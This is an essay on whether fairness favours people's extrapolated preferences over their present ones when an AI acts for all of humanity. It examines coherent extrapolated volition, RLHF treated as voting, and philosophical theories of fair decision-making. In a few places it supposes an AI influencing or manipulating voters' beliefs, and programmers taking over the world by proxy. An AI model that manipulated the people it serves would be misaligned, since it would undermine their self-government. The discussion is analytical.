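# Does fairness favor what people would want on reflection over what they want now?

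## What is the choice between present and extrapolated preferences?

Some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence would have it act for all people rather than for its owner or its builders. The designers of such a system must decide whether it should use each person's present preference or their extrapolated preference. A present preference is what the person wants now, as shown by a vote, a poll answer or a choice. An extrapolated preference is what the person would want after specified improvements, such as more knowledge, more time to think or better self-knowledge. Idealization is the step from the present preference to the extrapolated one. Moral philosophers and welfare economists worked with idealized preferences before anyone proposed them for machines. The best-known proposal to build them into an AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky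 set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

Developers already work with both. To train a chatbot on human feedback, they show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and adjust the model toward the responses people pick. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, analyze this as a kind of voting that combines conflicting present preferences into one collective ranking. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses extrapolation in the document describing the values it wants Claude to have. It hopes Claude will be good by the standard of a true, universal ethics, if there is one. If there isn't, it points to a "basin of consensus" that humanity's moral traditions might reach as they develop, and if there is no such basin, to the document's own ideals as reflection would refine them. This is not CEV, because it extrapolates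 traditions rather than individuals. It also concerns what a model should regard as good, not who should govern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), Yudkowsky objects to simply using what people want now because those wishes may be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that some wishes have adapted to oppressive conditions, and it treats preferences as evidence about how a system should behave rather than as the final standard. These objections to present preferences don't by themselves justify using extrapolated ones, which may have faults of their own. For example, nobody can observe extrapolated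 preferences, so someone has to predict them.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B, and the person he asks knows this. Fred's present preference is for box A, while his extrapolated preference, the one he would have if that one mistake were corrected, is for box B.

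Yudkowsky gives several accounts of what would go wrong if the helper just handed over box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would look back and wish he had chosen otherwise. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B. The accounts agree in this case, so it is natural to say that Fred wants box B. But they are not equivalent, because the claim that Fred wanted the box with the diamond is about Fred as he is, while the claim that he would have chosen box B had he known is about a better-informed Fred who does not exist.

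The difference starts to matter when the question gets harder. Yudkowsky next imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what program Fred would want a powerful AI to run. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. He might change in any of several ways, each leading him to want a different program, and today's Fred might not recognize any of the people he could become. Yet some of his present wishes are still relevant. Even though he has never seen a paperclip, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

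### What CEV asks

Under CEV, an AI would act on what humanity's extrapolated preferences agree on. Yudkowsky defines the extrapolation with four conditions, in wording he calls poetic. Two of these are that people "knew more", as in the diamond case, and that they "thought faster", which he extends to thinking better. His example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

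The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. In truth, Fred hates Steve and the explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants on extrapolation, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. The extrapolation here changes Fred's motives, in a direction he endorses, rather than correcting his factual beliefs.

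Finally, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". People form their views with others, so he wants the AI to model how they would influence one another, not what each would conclude alone.

Other writers idealize people's preferences less. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI might follow, including a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that behavior reveals, and informed preferences, which are what the person would want if rational and informed. Informed preferences correspond roughly to Yudkowsky's first two conditions, without the changes of character or the shared upbringing. A later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, replaces the four conditions with three improvements: more knowledge,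 more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. "What people would want on reflection" can therefore refer to several different targets, which can differ in what they imply the same person would want.

Since extrapolation can carry people a long way from where they stand, Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust it.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium distance. At long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible. Distance zero is the person's actual decision, so on this measure the choice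 between present and extrapolated preferences is partly a matter of degree.

Spread is unpredictability. An extrapolation has spread if there is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow and nothing available now could narrow that down. The case of the hunter-gatherer who might end up writing any of several programs also has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't.

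All three weaken the case for acting, though unevenly. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a particular future. If spread and muddle grew too large, he wanted it to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. In the same essay, he reconsidered and no longer treated these rules about agreement as a settled part of the starting design. The conditions are very demanding in any case. *Position* (2026) accepts the move from observed choices to an idealized target but faults CEV for making correctness depend on solving the whole extrapolation problem. The paper proposes first setting minimum standards for accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which even extrapolated wishes could not override.

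### Whom to count, what to count, how to combine

Choosing between present and extrapolated preferences is not enough to reach a decision. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three choices: standing is whom to count, measurement is which attitude to take from each of them and how to find it out, and aggregation is how to combine those attitudes into one decision. Baum argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the machine, because any process for settling them already contains an answer to each. For example, American women first gained the vote because men, who already had it, voted to extend it.

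Arbital's version of CEV gives standing to every living human, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes, and weights them equally. It leaves out the dead and other animals, though the extrapolated wishes of the living could still protect both. It measures extrapolated preferences and aggregates them by agreement, weighted by strength and clarity. Yudkowsky allows that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

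Training on human feedback instead uses annotators' present preferences between pairs of responses. Halpern and colleagues show that the usual method combines these preferences in much the same way as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores a model can assign, training ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's pick, which changes the rule to one that ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

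| Procedure | Whom it counts | Which attitude it takes | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Eligible citizens who vote | Present preference, on a ballot | Majority |
| Training on human feedback | Annotators | Present preference between two responses | Roughly a Borda count |
| CEV | All living humans | Extrapolated preference | Agreement, weighted by strength and clarity |

Designers can mix these columns freely. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) proposes a "virtual democracy" of our better selves, in which an algorithm predicts what more thoughtful versions of people would want. Hoang speaks favorably of combining the results with a rule that gives each option the score the median person would give it. This pairs idealized preferences with something close to ordinary voting. A designer could equally weight people's present preferences by strength.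 An argument about one column therefore does not carry over to the next. For example, a good reason to count everyone does not settle whether to count their present or their extrapolated preferences.

"Present preference" can also mean more than one thing. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. An autonomous car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked her how she ought to drive would save energy. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports the same gap. Users asked AI for truthfulness more often than any other value, yet they sometimes picked the answer with more errors.

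### The village well

Suppose five villagers can afford to repair one of two old wells. Three vote for the near well because the walk is short, and two vote for the far well because it holds more water. None of them knows that the near well contains arsenic. If they knew, all five would choose the far well, because none of them wants to drink poisoned water.

Under majority rule, the present preferences of the five people favor the near well by 3 to 2. Under the same rule, their extrapolated preferences, with one fact added, favor the far well by 5 to 0. Idealization looks strongest in this case because the distance is short, since anyone in the majority would change sides on seeing a test result, and there is almost no spread or muddle.

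Now suppose that both wells are clean, but the near one stands in the old burial ground, so repairing it means digging through graves. All five villagers know this, and no relevant fact is hidden from them. Three still want the near well because children and old people carry the water, and these three care most about a short walk. Two want the far well because they believe the living should leave the dead undisturbed. Thinking longer might change someone's mind in either direction, but nothing guarantees that it would. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any ends. On that view, the five may remain split 3 to 2 even when fully informed, and they agreed in the arsenic case only because they all already cared about not drinking poison.

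Extrapolation can even create a disagreement. If nobody had known about the graves, all five might have voted for the near well, and the discovery would have changed the vote from 5-0 to 3-2.

The other two choices can change the result without any villager changing their mind. If two herders who use the village's water each summer and also respect the graves are given standing, the far well wins by 4 to 3. The voting rule can also matter if the original five villagers have a third option, a spring higher up the hill. The three who want a short walk rank the near well first, the far well second and the distant spring last. The two who want to spare the graves rank the far well first, the spring second and the near well last. The near well still beats each alternative by 3 to 2, so it wins under majority rule. But it loses under a Borda count, because its average support against the other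 two options is 60%, while the far well's is 70% (40% against the near well and 100% against the spring). A rule that weighed strength of feeling might also favor the far well, if the two cared much more about the graves than the three did about the walk.

When people would still disagree after extrapolation, CEV usually leaves the matter alone. In Arbital's example, people may agree, on extrapolation, that they do not want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but still differ about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and let people choose their own pizza. This approach fails for the villagers, because they can repair only one well, and repairing neither would leave all five worse off. For such cases, Arbital suggests looking for something that one party likes and the other does not much mind, and then flipping a coin "or something" to decide who wins. People could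 use the same method to settle conflicts between their present preferences.

No one knows how often such splits would survive extrapolation, but several of these writers expect some to. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find. Hoang writes that human preferences may never converge, and *Positive Alignment* declines to assume a coherent endpoint. This raises a harder question than the diamond case does, which is whether fairness can still be a reason to use extrapolated preferences if they need not agree. In the arsenic case, every villager has a reason to prefer the far well, so nobody needs to appeal to fairness. In the graves case, somebody loses either way, so a defender of idealization has to explain why it is fairer to lose to what one's neighbors would want on reflection than to what they want now.

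Fairness can mean equal say, where each person has the same opportunity to influence the decision. This is a stricter form of the intuition Baum describes, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. By this standard, the villagers' ballot was fair even when it picked the poisoned well. Fairness can also mean equal consideration, where each person's interests get the same weight, whoever makes the decision. An official who tested the water and chose the far well could have treated all five villagers fairly in this sense without asking any of them.

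## How does the argument from fairness run, and does it reach idealization?

Yudkowsky came to fairness as someone who hoped to help build the AI. He asked what people with that much power would owe to everyone else, and much of his answer in the 2004 essay comes down to not being "jerks". Arbital's later page keeps the word and asks what the least jerky use of such a machine would be. Neither text lays the argument out step by step, but together they contain five premises:

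1. The people who build the AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else.
2. People sometimes ask for things that would hurt them because they are mistaken, and a considerate builder would not simply do as they ask.
3. People who disagree about the right answer can still accept the same method for finding it, provided they do so before they know what it will produce.
4. Extrapolating everyone's preferences is the obvious Schelling point, meaning an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out to all of them.
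5. Builders with bad values should follow advice that would correct their errors, and because our own values may be bad in ways we can't see, we should follow the same advice.

The conclusion is that the builders should choose CEV, which means that the AI should count everyone equally and should count extrapolated preferences instead of present ones. A plain vote also counts everyone equally, but it uses present preferences, so an argument for CEV over voting needs premises that support idealization. Only the premise about mistaken wishes is directly about idealization. The premise about the builders' vote supports only equal inclusion, and so does most of the case for a Schelling point. The other two premises give idealization some support, but less than they first seem to.

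### The builders' vote

Yudkowsky calls programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no special claim to decide for others. He defends this against someone called Dennis, who objects that by Dennis's own idea of fairness, Dennis should own the whole world. Yudkowsky's test is to let anyone advise him, but to delete the adviser's name before he reads the advice. Dennis then can't ask for the world for himself. He can only recommend a general policy, and giving the world to whoever demands it would help his rivals as much as it helped him.

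The test stops people from naming themselves, but a rule can favor a few people without naming them. One of Yudkowsky's correspondents suggested that some rare individual's vision might be a better goal than what humanity collectively wants. Yudkowsky replied that somebody would first have to define "better" or "wiser", and that programmers who used their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy. He added that if even the best people alive are not good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them too, and might as well extrapolate everyone.

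Political philosophers have a similar dispute about plural voting, in which some citizens cast more votes than others. Li (2022) argues against it and treats equal moral standing as a reason for equal votes. On this account, part of being an equal citizen is being an equal author of the political community. But Li is writing about real votes, and it is hard to see how a predicted preference makes anyone an author, since the person doesn't have to do anything. Yudkowsky partly grants that something is lost. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a role in the extrapolation, because he would feel he had taken part, but he guesses that CEV could work without it.

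A plain vote therefore satisfies this premise completely, while CEV satisfies it less fully. Yudkowsky concedes that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision, and that the programmers have to choose the first definition of extrapolation. Several definitions might be acceptable, and they might lead to different results. Someone also has to word a ballot question, but voters can read it and complain about it. Arbital also describes a version of CEV that gives the project's contributors a power nobody else has, because their extrapolated wishes, weighted by how much each contributed, could block the result.

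### Mistaken wishes

Suppose a friend who doesn't want to die asks you for orange juice, not knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisoned. Arbital uses this case to show that helping people can't just mean giving them what they ask for. If an AI did whatever people said, people would end up hurting themselves with "dumb wishes", and the builder who let that happen would be a jerk.

This premise bears on idealization, because the wish is a mistake in the sense that your friend would drop it on learning one more fact. But it supports something weaker than CEV, because you can just tell your friend that the juice is poisoned. In the case of Fred and the diamond, Yudkowsky says a helper might advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.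 Handing over box B or moving the diamond means acting on a prediction of what Fred would want. Advising him or opening the boxes leaves the choice with him. A considerate builder could likewise leave the choice with a whole electorate, by publishing what the AI knows and then holding the vote.

It is also unclear whether the premise is about fairness. If five friends ask for juice and you knowingly give all five the same poisoned juice, you have been cruel, but you have not favored any of them over the others. They had an equal say in what they got, and you treated their interests equally by giving them no weight. You lacked concern for them, which a good builder needs in addition to fairness. The complaint becomes one about fairness when mistakes are spread unevenly, so that granting everyone's requests helps people who know a lot and harms people who don't.

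### The reply on direct voting

Yudkowsky considered letting people vote, but thought it a bad idea for now because people's decisions don't match their volitions, his word for what they would want on extrapolation. A person's current decision already has some weight in the extrapolation, although it may be overridden if their later self would predictably be horrified by it. As people become wiser and better informed, their decisions and volitions should move closer together. Once the two match well enough, he expected direct votes to take over. This would need no special rule, because an accurate extrapolation of people who already want what they would want on reflection gives the same result as their votes. He described CEV as a "breathing space" in which humanity could grow up.

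Yudkowsky treats voting as the proper way for grown-up people to decide. He objects that present votes are poor evidence of what people want, not that voting is unfair. His reply depends entirely on the premise that people can be mistaken about what they want.

The village well shows that idealization removes mistakes, but an ordinary vote still has to settle the disagreement that remains. When the villagers chose the near well without knowing about the arsenic, their decision did not match their volitions. An arsenic test would fix that in an afternoon, and they could vote again. Now suppose that in the other version, where everyone knew the near well stood in the burial ground, no amount of further thought would change anyone's mind. Decisions and volitions then already match, so by Yudkowsky's own standard the villagers should vote, and the near well wins.

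One difficulty with the plan is deciding when people are ready. Suppose the AI predicts that 70% of people would favor some policy on reflection, but only 40% vote for it. Either the voters or the prediction could be mistaken, and we can't tell which from the 30-point gap. Another vote wouldn't settle the matter, because the voters' judgment is what is in doubt. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should stop when spread and muddle grow too large does not help when the AI is confident and wrong. A fixed date for the return to voting would avoid the problem, but it might come before people are ready.

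The plan may also be slower than it needs to be. Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV would harm people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning. He wanted them to work out their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for answers. That makes sense for moral questions, but villagers with arsenic in their well don't need time to mature before they see the test result.

CEV is fairer in one respect than literacy tests for voters, which took the vote away from some citizens and left it to others. CEV would suspend direct voting for everyone. People outside the project would all have equal influence, though nobody would have the influence that comes from voting.

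### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

Arbital compares disputes about values to a dispute between two physicists. Millikan believes that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams. Nannikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams, a million times less. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and both would dislike a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, which neither believes. But they can agree to build an AI that weighs evidence by the rules of probability and prefers simpler explanations, and let it work out the mass. People who disagree about what an AI should do could likewise agree that it should work out what everyone would want on reflection. Arbital adds that they will find this easier if the AI has not produced its answer yet, or never tells them the answer.

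Part of the attraction is that each side expects to win. In an exchange under *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022), one participant defends CEV and sees no great conflict between the extrapolated preferences of Catholics and those of secular people, on the grounds that Catholicism is false and would not survive reflection. A Catholic could welcome CEV because of the incompatible expectation that everyone who knew all the facts would come to the Church.

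That alone doesn't make their agreement unfair. Two people who take a dispute to court usually both expect to win, and the verdict isn't unfair just because one of them was wrong. It matters more whether the loser has any reason to accept the result, apart from having agreed to the procedure. Nannikan has such a reason, because he wanted the AI to use the true mass all along and now knows what it is. A Catholic whose own extrapolated self would have left the Church has a weaker reason of the same kind, since he would have come to agree. But according to Arbital, it is unlikely that all humans share the same underlying moral questions, and some people's extrapolated preferences would probably still conflict. The loser in such a conflict learns only that other people would want something else, not that he was wrong.

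Compromise can leave both sides fairly content in a dispute over values, whereas in a dispute about an electron it guarantees a false answer. Suppose two groups each value a complete victory at 1, a complete defeat at 0, and a compromise at 0.6. Each group is 90% sure that extrapolation would favor it, so each expects 0.9 from CEV and turns the compromise down. Only one can win, so their true chances add up to 100%, not 180%. At least one group therefore has a chance of 50% or less, and would prefer the compromise if it knew this.

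This is awkward for the whole argument, because accepting CEV is itself a present preference. If people accept it because they are wrong about where it leads, they are like the friend who asked for the juice, and a considerate builder should hesitate to act on what they say they want. The builder could tell them the odds first, but then some might refuse.

The agreement looks much fairer when people admit that they don't know who would win. Two groups that each put their chances at about half could reasonably accept CEV if the alternative were a fight that ruined them both. Yudkowsky takes a similar position. He says he doesn't know whether careful AI projects with different values would have anything to fight over, but he thinks they can agree not to care as long as none of them knows. That makes CEV a reasonable truce, which is a weaker claim than saying it gives each side what it is owed.

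Voting is also a method that people can accept before they know the result. Rosebury traces this idea to John Locke, who held that free and equal people, by agreeing to form a political community, also agree to be bound by its majority. The premise therefore doesn't favor extrapolation just because extrapolation is a method. But members of a small minority can usually tell that they would lose a vote held tomorrow, and so have little reason to accept one, whereas nobody can look up the result of an extrapolation. CEV may therefore win the consent of people who would reject a ballot, though their consent would depend on not knowing the result. This works only while the builders don't know the result either. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try about three definitions of extrapolation if the first ones failed, but he called it gerrymandering to go through several workable ones in search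 of one that suited them.

Uncertainty about the result doesn't make a method fair, either. Arbital gives an example, which it credits to Thomas Cederborg, in which people negotiate over the future and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Everyone has the same chance, and nobody knows who would win. Now suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the other 99%, the lottery offers a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, which is slightly worse on average than getting nothing. The 1% could then demand control of everything in return for doing no harm, even though the lottery treats everyone identically.

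### Is extrapolating everyone the obvious choice?

In the economist Thomas Schelling's best-known example of a Schelling point, two people have to meet in New York but have no way to agree on a place or time. Many of those he asked chose Grand Central Station at noon. Arbital argues that extrapolating everyone's preferences stands out in a similar way. Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated preferences, while Bob wants it to follow his. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, Alice would have to convince them that her extrapolated preferences are closer to theirs than Bob's are. But if that is what they care about, they would do better to have the AI extrapolate the preferences of all five.

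This is a good argument for including everyone, but it doesn't support idealization, because Alice and Bob both proposed extrapolated preferences from the start. Suppose instead that Alice wants the AI to obey her present instructions and Bob wants it to obey his. Carol, Dennis and Evelyn have no more reason to accept either proposal than before, and the obvious solution is to let all five vote.

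A critic commenting under the Arbital page denies that even equal inclusion stands out, and uses the same five names to present competing proposals. Alice wants equal weight for each living person. Bob wants it for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their current influence. Dennis wants to count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have lived in future generations. The critic says there are many more such proposals and none stands out enough to settle the disagreement.

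The page's reasons for drawing the line at living humans partly support the critic. Other mammals don't sponsor the project, can't withhold permission for it, and won't get angry at being left out. The physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us." These reasons are about power, and they would also let the builders leave out small children and uncontacted tribes. Arbital includes both groups anyway, mainly because ignoring powerless people who are alive and will have to live in the resulting future seems worse than ignoring the dead. That is a decent reason, but it isn't about power. Someone who applied the reasons of power consistently would end up closer to Carol's proposal than to Alice's.

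The critic also asks whether equal weights would keep the peace. Equal weights would give almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator far less influence than they have now. The critic argues that the natural way to prevent a fight is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. The critic then imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow. Sharing all resources equally would draw justified objections, and so would leaving everything as it is. A richer future might satisfy people who just want a good life, but many people also care how the rest of the world goes, and their wishes for it will still conflict.

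Giving people more weight the more trouble they could cause encourages them to become more dangerous. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), an online essay, argues for broad representation partly on these grounds. If whoever builds the AI first controls the future, people have a reason to race and to put everyone else at risk. A firm commitment to equal weights would remove much of that reason. The critic's point still holds in practice, because the people who would have to make the commitment are largely those who would lose by it. In any case, the argument is about how to avoid a war over AI, and a settlement that avoids war can still be unfair.

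Every proposal on the critic's list is about whom to count. Even if Alice is right that equal weight for each living person stands out, we still have to decide whether to count what those people want now or what they would want on reflection. Voting stands out more than extrapolation here. "One person, one vote" is already the rule in elections that billions of people know, and Carol, Dennis and Evelyn would recognize it without reading an essay on AI. Extrapolation also comes in several versions, such as the four conditions of 2004 and the three improvements on the Arbital page, so two people who independently chose "extrapolate everyone" might mean different things by it. Voting has variants too, but its simplest form, in which each adult has one vote and the option with the most votes wins, is as obvious a choice for people who can't confer as any political method.

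A defender of CEV can answer that what stands out depends on what people have already ruled out. If everyone agreed that present votes carry too many mistakes, they would rule out voting, and extrapolation might stand out among the methods left. But the case for extrapolation would then depend on the premise about mistaken wishes, not on fairness alone.

### Advice for bad builders

Suppose the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence. According to Arbital, programming in their own values would have led to a future devoted to glorious deaths in battle. If they suspected that they might be wrong, they couldn't simply tell the machine to do what is right, because it would need a question it could compute. They also couldn't tell it to adopt the values of some later century, since values can get worse as well as better. But they could specify which kinds of change count as improvement,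 such as a change of mind that comes from learning new facts. Arbital suggests that we are in the same position, and that later generations may find some of our values as strange as we find those of the Greeks.

Yudkowsky had tried the idea on a harder case. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who want to destroy Israel and the United States but are careful enough to fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. To find safeguards for themselves, they ask what they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an is useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that he could accept and that would still lead him out of his errors, and their best argument is that he would want them to follow the same advice. Yudkowsky, who takes himself to be the builder they have in mind, thinks they would tell him to distrust his present self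 and extrapolate, and to include the whole world, since they couldn't get him to include only Muslims.

This advice is to include the whole world and to distrust one's present self. A vote satisfies the first part, which is equal inclusion again and protects against bad builders by outnumbering them. Only the second part supports idealization, and the terrorists have a special reason to give it. About a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would probably lose a vote. Yudkowsky expects them to ask for an extrapolation that runs far enough for everybody to see the truth of Islam, and they would accept this method because they are confident that it will prove them right.

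People disagree about whether extrapolation would correct a bad builder. Soares guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would lead to much the same future as extrapolating all of humanity's, because his better-informed self would probably hand the decision to everyone. One reader of his essay replied that people's values have many possible endpoints and that no method of extrapolation is neutral between them. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* extends Soares's optimism to dictators. It attributes much of their cruelty to the demands of staying in power, which would disappear if they already had everything they wanted. Several readers disagreed. One argued that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that a zealot who has come to see hell as part of a just world might still want it after losing his faith. That reader thought an AI under Putin's control would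 be worse than human extinction. Both sides are guessing, since nobody has observed the process. If the pessimists are even partly right, the protection against bad builders comes mainly from counting everyone else, which a vote also does.

### Locking in today's values

The Greek example does show a problem with votes that bind everyone forever. If all the Greeks had voted this way on what the AI should do, each of them would have had an equal say, but everyone born later would have had none. Soares makes the same point using the Romans, and rejects fixing every aspect of the future at once through a binding vote of all humanity.

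The problem comes from the word "forever". Suppose instead that every twenty years the AI asks everyone alive what they want, and each vote can reverse the one before. The Greeks could then pursue glorious deaths for a century, but they couldn't impose that ideal on anyone who outgrows it. Later generations could revise the decision using their own judgment, without a machine predicting where their thinking will lead. Today's values would no longer be final, but the AI would still act on present preferences at every step.

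In a related test, Yudkowsky asks whether a starting arrangement can later change into others. He used it against the proposal that the AI should serve each individual's extrapolated wishes separately. A collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, he argued, but separate individuals have no way to redesign the whole, so giving them power separately would be a "one-way hatch". A repeatable vote passes this test because voters could adopt a bill of rights, CEV, or a different voting rule. CEV also passes, so the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

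Repeatable votes have weaknesses. A majority could abolish later votes, or do something that no later vote can undo, such as wiping out a people. The AI could also influence how the voters think. Arbital raises this objection to simply asking what people will believe in a thousand years, since the AI would have helped to form those beliefs. It also objects that people left to themselves might accidentally alter their own brains and end up in a state of empty bliss. To prevent such outcomes, the builders would need some fixed rules, for example that every generation gets a vote and that no vote may authorize anything irreversible. Those rules are also a lock-in, though a much smaller one than a lock-in of Greek values, and somebody still has to choose them.

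steven0461, in *steven0461’s shortform feed*, presses this worry further. The pseudonymous author doubts the usefulness of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity takes its time over its values before it makes any lasting decision. An intelligence that could shield people's thinking from bad influences while letting good ones through would have to know which were which. It would then understand extrapolation well enough to calculate much of the answer directly, without waiting for people to live through the process.

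That may be true of perfect protection, but votes don't need perfect protection. A court can stop people from bribing jurors without knowing what verdict the jury should reach. Similarly, a rule against canceling elections, or against secret persuasion by the AI, doesn't require a theory of what the voters would want in the end. The objection is stronger where influences are hard to classify. An AI that answers voters' questions will change their minds, and whether it has informed or manipulated them may depend on the same distinctions that a theory of extrapolation would have to draw.

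The clearest advantage of idealization over repeated votes is speed. If people are going to regret a practice, extrapolation could in principle end it before they do. As Yudkowsky puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." An inclusive vote would also have dealt with much of slavery, because the first ballot would have included the enslaved people and women who had no vote in ancient Athens. The advantage is greater where the victims can't vote at all. Yudkowsky thinks later generations might condemn keeping chimpanzees in cages, for example, as we condemn slavery. If he is right, a vote can't help the chimpanzees until most voters have changed their minds, while an AI that predicted the change correctly could free them now.

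## What do theories of fairness say should be counted?

The arguments for CEV appeal to fairness without defining it. Philosophers and economists have defined it, but they disagree about what a fair decision has to count. Some count votes, some count interests, and others start from what people owe one another. None of these approaches is quite the same as counting preferences, so it isn't obvious which theories favor extrapolation.

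### Having a say

Ana wants her town to close its main street to cars. If the town closes it because she and her neighbors voted for that, she has influenced the decision. If the council closes it without asking anyone, the decision matches her preference, but she had no influence on it. She can also vote and lose, in which case she had influence but the decision doesn't match her preference.

Having an equal say means having equal influence on a decision, whether or not one gets what one wants. Suppose the council has a machine that correctly predicts what each resident would want after a year of studying traffic, and the council follows the majority of these predictions. If Ana is in that majority, the decision matches what she would want on reflection. She still hasn't had a say, because she did nothing to bring the decision about.

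A defender of CEV could reply that Ana did have influence, because if her considered view had been different, the machine would have predicted something different and the street might have stayed open. That does make CEV better than a council that ignores her. But a prescription also depends on the patient's blood pressure, and nobody thinks this gives the patient a say in it. To have a say, Ana has to be able to use her influence by deciding what to support. Yudkowsky would give her present decisions some weight in the extrapolation, which is a little influence of the right kind. But she can't tell how a decision today would change the prediction, so she can't use that influence to pursue a particular outcome.

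Philosophers who defend giving people an equal say offer different reasons why influence should matter even if a good prediction would give Ana a better street. Some of these reasons count against extrapolation more than others.

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the premise that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what those interests are, and each person's judgment tends to favor their own. If a ruler claimed to have balanced everyone's interests, the others would have to take this on trust, whereas they can see for themselves that they each have one vote. This objection applies to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) even if CEV works perfectly, because someone who dislikes the result can't inspect the extrapolated preferences to check that the machine gave theirs the same weight as everyone else's.

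In a pair of articles called "Rule Over None" (2014), Niko Kolodny doubts that democracy's value lies in what influence does for each individual. He objects to hierarchy, and argues that people with less say over the rules everyone lives under are the inferiors of those with more. A machine that gave no one any influence would not obviously create such a hierarchy, so his argument applies less to extrapolation itself than to the people who define it and switch it on. A few programmers who chose the definition would have far more influence than anyone else, but much of this objection would disappear if the public chose it by an equal vote.

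David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), points out that tossing a coin is also fair, since everyone has equal influence on the result when no one has any. If people wanted only fairness from a procedure, they might as well toss a coin. They prefer to vote partly because they expect a vote to choose better. This seems to support extrapolation, which might choose better still, but Estlund denies that knowing the right answer gives anyone the right to impose it. On his view, whoever rules also needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and an accurate prediction does not by itself provide one.

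### Counting interests

The economist John Harsanyi had a different picture of fairness, in which nobody votes. To judge a society impartially, he argued, ask how good it would look to you if you had an equal chance of turning out to be any of its members. If there are *n* people, and *U₁* to *Uₙ* measure how well things go for each of them, a rational person in that position would want the average to be as high as possible:

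*W* = (*U₁* + *U₂* + … + *Uₙ*) / *n*

The formula applies equal consideration literally, giving each person a weight of 1/*n*, but it doesn't say what *U* measures. Most of economics measures it by the preferences that people reveal in what they choose and say. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi argues that welfare economics and ethics should instead use informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, which resembles Fred's boxes, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B but would want medicine A if he knew that it works better. An earlier essay by Harsanyi, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), calls informed preferences "true" preferences and also requires the person to reason as carefully as possible and be in a good state of mind for making a rational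 choice.

Harsanyi's idea of informed preferences still leaves people to decide what is good for them. A drug addict may conclude, after thinking carefully about the facts, that he would be better off without the drug. If he shows that he means it, for example by going to a doctor, Harsanyi treats quitting as his informed preference, even if he gives in to the next craving. If he concludes after equally careful thought that he is better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that too. Most patients in terrible pain would want strong painkillers, but Freud refused them in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. In these cases, the best evidence of the informed preference is something the person said or did.

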